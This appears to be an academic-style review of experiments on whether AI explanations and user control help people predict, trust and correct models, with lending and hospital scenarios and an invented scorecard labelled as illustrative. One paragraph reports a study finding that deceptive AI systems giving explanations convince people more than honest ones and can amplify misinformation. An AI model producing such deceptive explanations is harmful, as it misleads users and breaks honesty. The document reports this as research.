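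The narrow interval applies only to the average, and the studies differ widely. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread they report, most lie between zero and almost 0.4. Explanations raise trust on average, but a designer can infer little from that about their effect in her own system.

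A correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust. Someone who already likes a system may rate both its explanations and its reliability highly. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the average is little evidence of whether people relied on the systems appropriately.

People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of different accuracy, with explanations that matched the classifier's workings well or badly. Accuracy influenced trust more than the quality of the explanations did. For the most accurate classifier (97%), average stated trust was 2.7 with either kind of explanation, and people felt they understood the classifier about equally well.

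Participants rated the inaccurate classifiers as less predictable, although one of them was wrong 97% of the time. If a classifier chooses between two labels and is wrong that often, anyone who can do the task can predict its output almost perfectly by expecting the wrong label. The participants' predictability ratings seem to have reflected how often the classifier gave the answer they thought was right, not how well they could forecast its output.

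Explanations can also make people believe falsehoods. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main result in its title and reports that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation. Someone who measured only how much people believed the system would count this as a success for the explanations.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

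*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. Across several experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weight it gave each feature, while others saw only the features and its price estimate.

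People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates better, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

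This result conflicts with the expectation that better prediction leads to better intervention. To spot a wrong estimate, participants had to consider the apartment as well as the model. A participant could predict that the model would add a fixed sum for each bathroom without asking whether a third bathroom in a tiny apartment was worth that much.

It also weakens one defence of explanations. Buijsman argues that experiments with disappointing results provide little evidence about the value of understanding, because their explanations did not improve people's understanding. That is a fair reply to many experiments, but in this one people learned to predict the model better and still became worse at catching its mistakes.

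Buijsman's reply fits a study by Hase and Bansal (2020) much better. *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Participants took forward and counterfactual simulation tests before and after receiving explanations. The study found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that compares an input with typical examples helped people predict how changes to the input would affect the model's output.

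The participants' ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped them predict. A company that asks customers whether its explanations are useful may therefore keep a method that teaches them nothing about the model.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

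Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but they get no such warning when a wrong answer comes with a coherent explanation. As models get better at avoiding contradictions, readers may lose this warning faster than the models' error rate falls.

Warnings have had limited success as well. The same page describes an experiment where 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and responses that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

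Reducing overreliance may not help if people also reject more correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A person who accepts every answer scores 70. If a disclaimer makes her reject 10 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and she answers those 30 questions herself with a 50% chance of being right on each, she gains 5 points and loses 10 on average. Her score falls to 65, even though she accepts fewer wrong answers.

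*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent judgements from people and AI, so that nobody has to decide when to follow the system. But if a fixed rule combines the two judgements, the person no longer has the final say, so this approach may improve accuracy but reduce her power to intervene.

Some experiments are more favourable to explanations. Buijsman describes a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped. Buijsman also cites two studies in which explanations designed to make the system's output easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance.

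How easily people can check an explanation may be why these results differ from the experiment in which explanations raised reliance on wrong answers. People can follow an explanation of a puzzle step by step and find the mistake, but an explanation of a factual claim may contain only more factual claims, which they can't check without looking them up. This would also explain the weak results with hotel reviews, since nobody can verify that a particular word indicates a fake. It is still a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in other ways.

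A short training in how to use a model can make people more willing to use it without making them better at recognising when it fails. Buijsman reports an experiment in which 758 consultants worked on creative product ideas or business problems, some of them with GPT-4. On the business problems, where the model lacked relevant information, consultants with GPT-4 gave answers that were 23% worse than those of unaided colleagues. The drop was 29% for those who had received a short training in using GPT-4 and 16% for those who hadn't. GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, which may do much better on these problems, but a short training can still have this effect.

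### A little control over the output

People often stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people some control would change this. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and chose whether to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts or only their own.

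Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustments allowed made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. Those who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were. Their forecasts improved too, because the algorithm was in fact better.

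The improvement could occur even if people's adjustments made the algorithm's forecasts worse, because having some control persuaded people to use the algorithm. Suppose a person's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 15. If she can change each of the algorithm's forecasts by at most two points, then even if every change is a mistake, her average error cannot exceed 17, which is still better than she would do alone.

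Now suppose the algorithm is off by 25 points. Adjusting its forecast by two points could reduce the error to 23 at best, so she should ignore it and forecast alone. Yet being able to make that small adjustment might make this algorithm just as attractive to her. A company could use this effect to get people to accept bad forecasts.

The experiment tests what makes people willing to use an algorithm. Whether that willingness is warranted depends on how well the algorithm forecasts, which a slider does not change. Dietvorst and colleagues' result therefore does not directly support the claim that warranted trust requires the power to intervene. But it suggests that Sterz and colleagues were right to worry about pseudo-options, since people may respond to control that gives them almost no influence over the outcome.

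### Correcting the model

Control over the model itself can instead reduce trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which about 150 people reviewed an image detector's output over several rounds. The detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and some participants could correct its detections. Those participants trusted it less than the others did.

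People who could correct the detector reported less trust in it than those who could not. The experimenters detected no effect of the change in accuracy on trust. But people who made corrections and saw accuracy rise were more likely to believe the detector was updating correctly than those who saw accuracy stay the same.

This result differs from Dietvorst and colleagues' result, perhaps because correcting a detector requires people to look for its mistakes. A forecaster can move a number by two points and think she has improved the forecast without finding out whether the original was wrong. The two experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues recorded whether people chose to use the algorithm, while the detector's users rated their trust.

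We cannot say that the detector's users were right to trust it less. If they had overestimated it before, looking for mistakes made their trust more accurate. But by Jacovi and colleagues' test, their trust was warranted only if it would also have risen or fallen with the detector's accuracy.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) suggests that the effect also depends on the task. A user who corrects a model on a subjective task, such as judging whether a remark is rude, may be teaching it her own standard, whereas each correction on a task with a correct answer reminds her that the model was wrong.

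Looking for an AI system's mistakes doesn't necessarily help people rely on it more appropriately. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people judged hotel reviews with LIME highlights and took part in a debugging exercise meant to make them more critical of the classifier. Afterwards they relied on it less, but not more appropriately. Seeing the classifier's weaknesses early may have taught them that it makes mistakes, but not where it makes them.

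### Explanations together with control

If trust in AI requires both prediction and intervention, people should do best when they can see why a system gave an output and also change what it does. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this combination in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They asked 77 people to improve a classifier that sorted messages by whether they were about hockey or baseball.

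One group used a program that showed which words had led to each classification and how much weight each word had. A user who saw that the classifier had treated an irrelevant word as a sign of hockey could reduce that word's weight. The other group saw no explanations and could only teach the classifier by labelling messages.

People with the explanations and the additional controls understood the classifier 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can support both prediction and intervention, because users could act on what they had learned and see the effect. But the classifier was simple enough to explain faithfully. It added up evidence from individual words, so changing a word's weight had roughly the effect a user would expect. Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct language models show that changes to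 larger systems often don't have the expected effect.

The experiment also cannot show whether the explanations, the control or the combination helped. Without explanations, people who could change the weights of words might have corrected the classifier just as efficiently, or they might have guessed and made it worse. To find out, researchers need to compare four groups: people given both explanations and control, only explanations, only control, or neither.

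Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*, which reports two experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a better one. Some participants saw explanations, some could give the model feedback, some had both and some had neither. With the weaker model, people found explanations frustrating if they could not give feedback. They could see what was wrong but could not correct it. The results with the better model suggested that designers should not ask for detailed feedback without giving explanations.

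These results support giving people explanations and control together, but mostly because of how people experience a system. They measure frustration, not how well someone predicts the model or corrects its errors. Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that people expected the model to correct itself over time, whether or not they had given it feedback or seen explanations. Someone who relies on a model because she expects it to learn from its mistakes will be wrong if nobody retrains it.

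## How should explanation methods be designed and tested if both are required?

Most of the experiments on explanations measured how much people trusted a system, how often they followed it or how many decisions they got right. An explanation could do well on all of these and still leave people unable to predict the system or change what it does. Kulesza and colleagues came closer to testing both abilities, because their participants had to use what they had learned about a classifier to correct it. If trust needs both, developers should test each separately, since an explanation may supply only one.

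### Who has to predict and change what

Before a lender tests explanations of its model, it should decide who will use them, what those people have to predict and what they can change. Advisers who tell rejected applicants what to change before reapplying have to predict how the changes would affect the model's decision, and the applicants have to be able to make them. The lender's engineers have to predict the effects of retraining, so they may need a different explanation.

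Orgad and colleagues ask researchers for much the same thing. They say that developers who choose training data need to know how individual examples affect the model, clinicians need explanations in medical terms, and auditors need summaries of the whole system. They count a decision as an action only if the person would not have made it without the explanation. If an adviser already tells everyone to borrow less, repeating that advice after seeing an explanation does not count.

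### Measuring prediction

The lender could randomly divide its advisers into three groups. One group studies past decisions, another studies the same decisions with explanations, and a third spends the same length of time running the model on any applications it likes, without explanations. All the advisers then predict the model's decisions on new applications, without explanations that might give the answer away. If free access to the model works as well as the explanations, as Shen would expect, the lender doesn't need an explanation method to improve its advisers' predictions.

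Some of the new applications should combine features that rarely occurred together in the old ones. Suppose self-employed applicants have nearly always had irregular incomes. Advisers can then learn little from past decisions about which of the two the model responds to, so the test should include self-employed people with steady incomes and employees with irregular ones. The lender should report the results for these unusual cases separately, because an overall score can hide poor performance on them. Advisers who get 81 of 90 ordinary cases right but only 2 of 10 unusual ones still score 83% overall.

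### Measuring the effect of interventions

The lender also has to make the changes the explanation recommends and see whether they have the predicted effect. It can test a change to an application in seconds by editing the form and rerunning the model. But a real pay rise also affects an applicant's savings, so the lender has to follow some applicants who actually make the changes.

Orgad and colleagues apply a similar test to explanations of a model's internals. An explanation identifies the right parts if changing them produces the predicted effect and does not affect unrelated behaviour. For example, if a neuron controls only how positive a review sounds, changing it should alter the tone but not the facts. Orgad and colleagues recommend using standard benchmarks to check that the change has not made the model worse at other tasks. The lender also has to look for side effects, because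 an applicant who closes an old account may get the loan but lose a cheap overdraft.

They also object to researchers who compare interpretability methods only with each other. A method should have to beat simple alternatives, such as prompting or fine-tuning, which did better than steering in AxBench. For the lender, the simple alternative might be to tell every rejected applicant to ask for a loan one-fifth smaller.

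Finally, the lender has to check that people can make the changes. Applicants may lack the money, and advisers may lack the time to find a suitable change. Orgad and colleagues note that intervening inside a model also takes specialist knowledge, and that most methods require access to the model's parameters, which the owners of powerful models often keep private. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can't apply a correction to the model's internals, even if the correction worked well in the laboratory.

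### An invented scorecard

Suppose the lender gets these results, which are made up for illustration:

| Test | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' predictions of the model's decisions | 70% right | 85% right |
| Recommended changes that turned a rejection into an approval | 12 of 20 (everyone asks for a fifth less) | 11 of 20 |

Advisers made half as many prediction errors with the explanation. If enough advisers took part, the lender can claim that the explanation improves prediction on applications like those in the test. The lender would need more evidence to claim that the improvement will last when applicants change, or that advisers learned more from the explanation than they would have by running the model themselves.

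The lender also can't claim that the explanation helps advisers recommend changes that work, or that the fixed advice is better. If the two kinds of advice were equally good, their results would still differ by at least one success in about seven out of eight tests of this size. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points in favour of the explanation to 36 points against it. The lender would need to test about 1,500 recommendations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 55% and 60%. About 90 of each would be enough if the rates were 55% and 75%.

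The advisers might predict well and still give poor advice. They may have learned that the model usually rejects people with low savings, when it relies on missed payments, which often go with low savings. Applicants who save more will gain little. The explanation might also name the right feature but mislead advisers about the direction or size of its effect, which the theorems about feature attribution show is possible.

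Whether the lender should use the explanation depends on its purpose. It may already be good enough for an auditor who only has to anticipate the model's decisions. For the advisers, the lender has no reason yet to base its recommendations on the explanation, because the fixed advice is cheaper and has done no worse so far.

### Useful explanations and consistent ones

Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well researchers have shown that the action works (validation). A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" does badly on both. The lender's explanation is concrete, because it tells each applicant what to change, but poorly validated. Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning study that did well on both. Its researchers estimated how each training example affected the robot's behaviour, removed the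 harmful examples and achieved the best results to date with only 33% of the original data.

This standard is weaker than requiring both prediction and intervention, since a probe that only flags likely errors can meet it. But it is stricter than the way researchers usually judge such work. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained of insufficient actionability.

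Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start from consistency instead. When several explanation methods agree, people may take this as evidence that the explanation is right. Schuster and Boge reply that the methods could all be wrong in the same way, so each must first pass two checks of its own:

- It gives similar explanations for similar models, or for similar cases with similar outputs.
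- It gives different explanations for clearly different ones, with some exceptions.

Agreement between methods counts only then, and the methods must also differ where they should. Popular methods have failed these checks. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most heatmap methods produced very similar heatmaps for a trained network and an untrained one with random parameters. In another study, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of heatmap although the network's prediction stayed the same.

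The hospital model that flags scans with a portable scanner's tag shows how hard the checks can be to apply. For a tagged scan from ward A, one version of SHAP gave the ward 0.225 and the tag 0.275. For another model, which ignores the tag and flags every scan from ward A, the same calculation gives the ward 0.275 and the tag 0.225. The explanations are nearly the same, although the models depend on different features.

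Whether this counts as a failure depends on how different the models are. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the models' outputs will usually be enough to judge this. On the original scans, the two models agree in 950 of 1,000 cases, so they look similar and should get similar explanations. After the hospital assigns scanners by coin toss, they agree in only about half, so they should get different explanations. The checks therefore need shifted cases as much as the prediction test does.

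A tester who wants to know whether a model responds to a tag can erase the tag and run the model again. Schuster and Boge therefore seem too pessimistic about how explanations can be checked. They accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, but think consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with.

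They also want researchers to rely less on testing explanations with people and more on rigorous tests of the methods themselves. Orgad and colleagues disagree, at least for explanations meant to help users make decisions, because users may be unable to use an accurate explanation. Developers can do both kinds of test, starting with the cheaper one. For example, they can reject a method that gives the same picture for trained and untrained networks before paying anyone to take part in an experiment.

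### Causal models or expert verification

Karimi thinks there is a correct standard for explanations, the true causal model, which he considers necessary for explaining AI. He divides questions about AI into six groups, covering the data, the model and its decisions.

Karimi's proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The conclusion that a wrong model will get at least one answer wrong follows almost directly from this assumption. But an adviser who asks only whether a smaller loan would be approved may get the right answer from a model that is wrong about everything else. Karimi admits that people rarely have the true causal model and presents it as an ideal to approximate. He also allows that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases when nobody intends to intervene, which is a good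 reason to test prediction and intervention separately.

Afroogh, Karimi and colleagues would stop explaining opaque models to users, because any explanation simple enough to understand leaves out or distorts what the model does. They prefer models that experts can understand directly, when these perform well enough. Otherwise, they want experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the system if it does well.

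In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. That is a serious failure, but the figure does not show that the explanations contributed to the drop, since the biased advice alone could have misled the clinicians.

When nobody has a causal model, Karimi would build an approximate one and improve it with users' help, while Afroogh and colleagues would verify the AI's outputs. A lender can use verification to learn how often its model is right, and perhaps for whom, but this doesn't show a rejected applicant what to change. Verification also comes too late when the real outcome takes years to emerge, as it does with a mortgage.

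Designers should test models that people can read in the same way as explanations. Participants who saw the weights of a simple apartment-price model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at catching its large mistakes. A lender can't assume that its advisers will use a readable model well just because they can predict its decisions.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

Another response is to change what people have to do. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, points out that a doctor given a diagnosis by an AI system has to judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's reasoning is sound. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the doctor's own hypotheses, usually without recommending an answer.

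In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool narrows them down to three, and she asks about basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The tool lists the evidence for this diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then ask about melanoma. Miller intends this process for decisions that are important and infrequent enough to justify the time.

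The doctor no longer has to predict whether a recommendation will be right, and she chooses which possibilities to examine. But she still has to know how often the tool leaves the true condition off its shortlist, and whether its evidence is sound. If that evidence comes from feature attributions, it has their weaknesses.

Experimental results conflict. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which this design improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with recommendations, though people rejected correct advice slightly more often. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. His participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. In the evaluative version, they had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against,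 and they made little use of it.

Kornowicz points out that people in the earlier work classified house prices using only six facts and saw some evidence from the start. Either difference may explain the conflicting results. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore evidence without a recommendation, and some had no AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

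Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes. Suppose two analysts each examine 100 cases, half of which contain a match. One finds 30 of the 50 matches and raises 10 false alarms, and the other finds 40 and raises 20. Both are right 70 times, but the second analyst accuses twice as many innocent people. Researchers can measure this difference with the criterion

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of matches found, F is the share of non-matches wrongly accepted, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means that someone accepts weaker evidence. The first analyst's c is about 0.29 and the second's about −0.29.

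Benk and Miller found that, compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered c by 0.19 and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. These comparisons with the no-AI group do not show that plain recommendations and evidence alone have different effects. A lower c, meaning less caution, is not always bad, since people without AI were cautious and a little less caution may suit some tasks. But the result gives testers a good reason to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

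### Explaining the decision, not the system

Buijsman argues that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. An opaque system can help them as long as its output is not too close to the decision itself. He gives three examples:

| Use | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests | Clinicians diagnose the patient from the test results |
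| Breast cancer screening | Replaces one of two radiologists and reads each image independently | A radiologist reads every image, and the hospital investigates if either reader flags it |
| Health insurance claims | Approves claims with high scores | Staff assess the remaining claims without AI help |

The insurance example fits his proposal best. If the system wrongly approves a claim, the company loses money, but no customer has to challenge a rejection that nobody can explain, because an employee has examined every rejected claim and can give reasons. The company still has to check a sample of the automatic approvals, so someone needs to know roughly what mistakes the system makes.

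The other two leave some decisions unexplained. A clinician can explain a sepsis diagnosis by the tests she ran, but if the system's suggestions led her to skip a test, she may be unable to explain that choice. Buijsman assumes that clinicians will remain skilled at choosing tests. In breast screening, if only the AI system flags a woman's image, the radiologist who saw nothing wrong can't tell her what prompted the follow-up. She will get an explanation of her final diagnosis, but may not learn why she had to wait weeks for it.

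These arrangements can reduce the need to explain the AI system without removing the need to predict it. They also give staff more power than a button for rejecting its output would, because staff have done part of the work themselves. A hospital can test this by comparing decisions made with and without the tool, and by checking whether staff notice when testers remove a useful suggestion.

### Costs of understanding and control

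Better understanding takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a plain recommendation. At that rate, someone who makes 200 decisions a day would need an extra 65 minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for sorting email.

Access also helps people who want to exploit a system, and Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations may help them too. If anyone could run the insurer's model at will, a fraudster could keep adjusting a false claim until it qualified for automatic payment. The insurer could let only independent testers run the model, but customers would then have to trust the testers.

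A simplification can help one person and mislead another. Schuster and Boge describe the choice of how much to simplify, following the philosopher Søgaard, as minimising a weighted sum:

cost = error + w × length

Suppose five rules misdescribe 10% of a lender's decisions and fifty rules misdescribe 2%. For a busy adviser, each extra rule might matter as much as one percentage point of error (w = 1). The totals are then 15 (10 + 5) and 52 (2 + 50), so she should use the five rules. An auditor with a month to spare might set w at 0.1, which makes the totals 10.5 and 7, so she should use the fifty. The calculation leaves out which decisions the rules get wrong. If the five rules are wrong only about applicants over 60, they will serve an adviser whose client is 30, but an auditor who relies on them could miss age discrimination.
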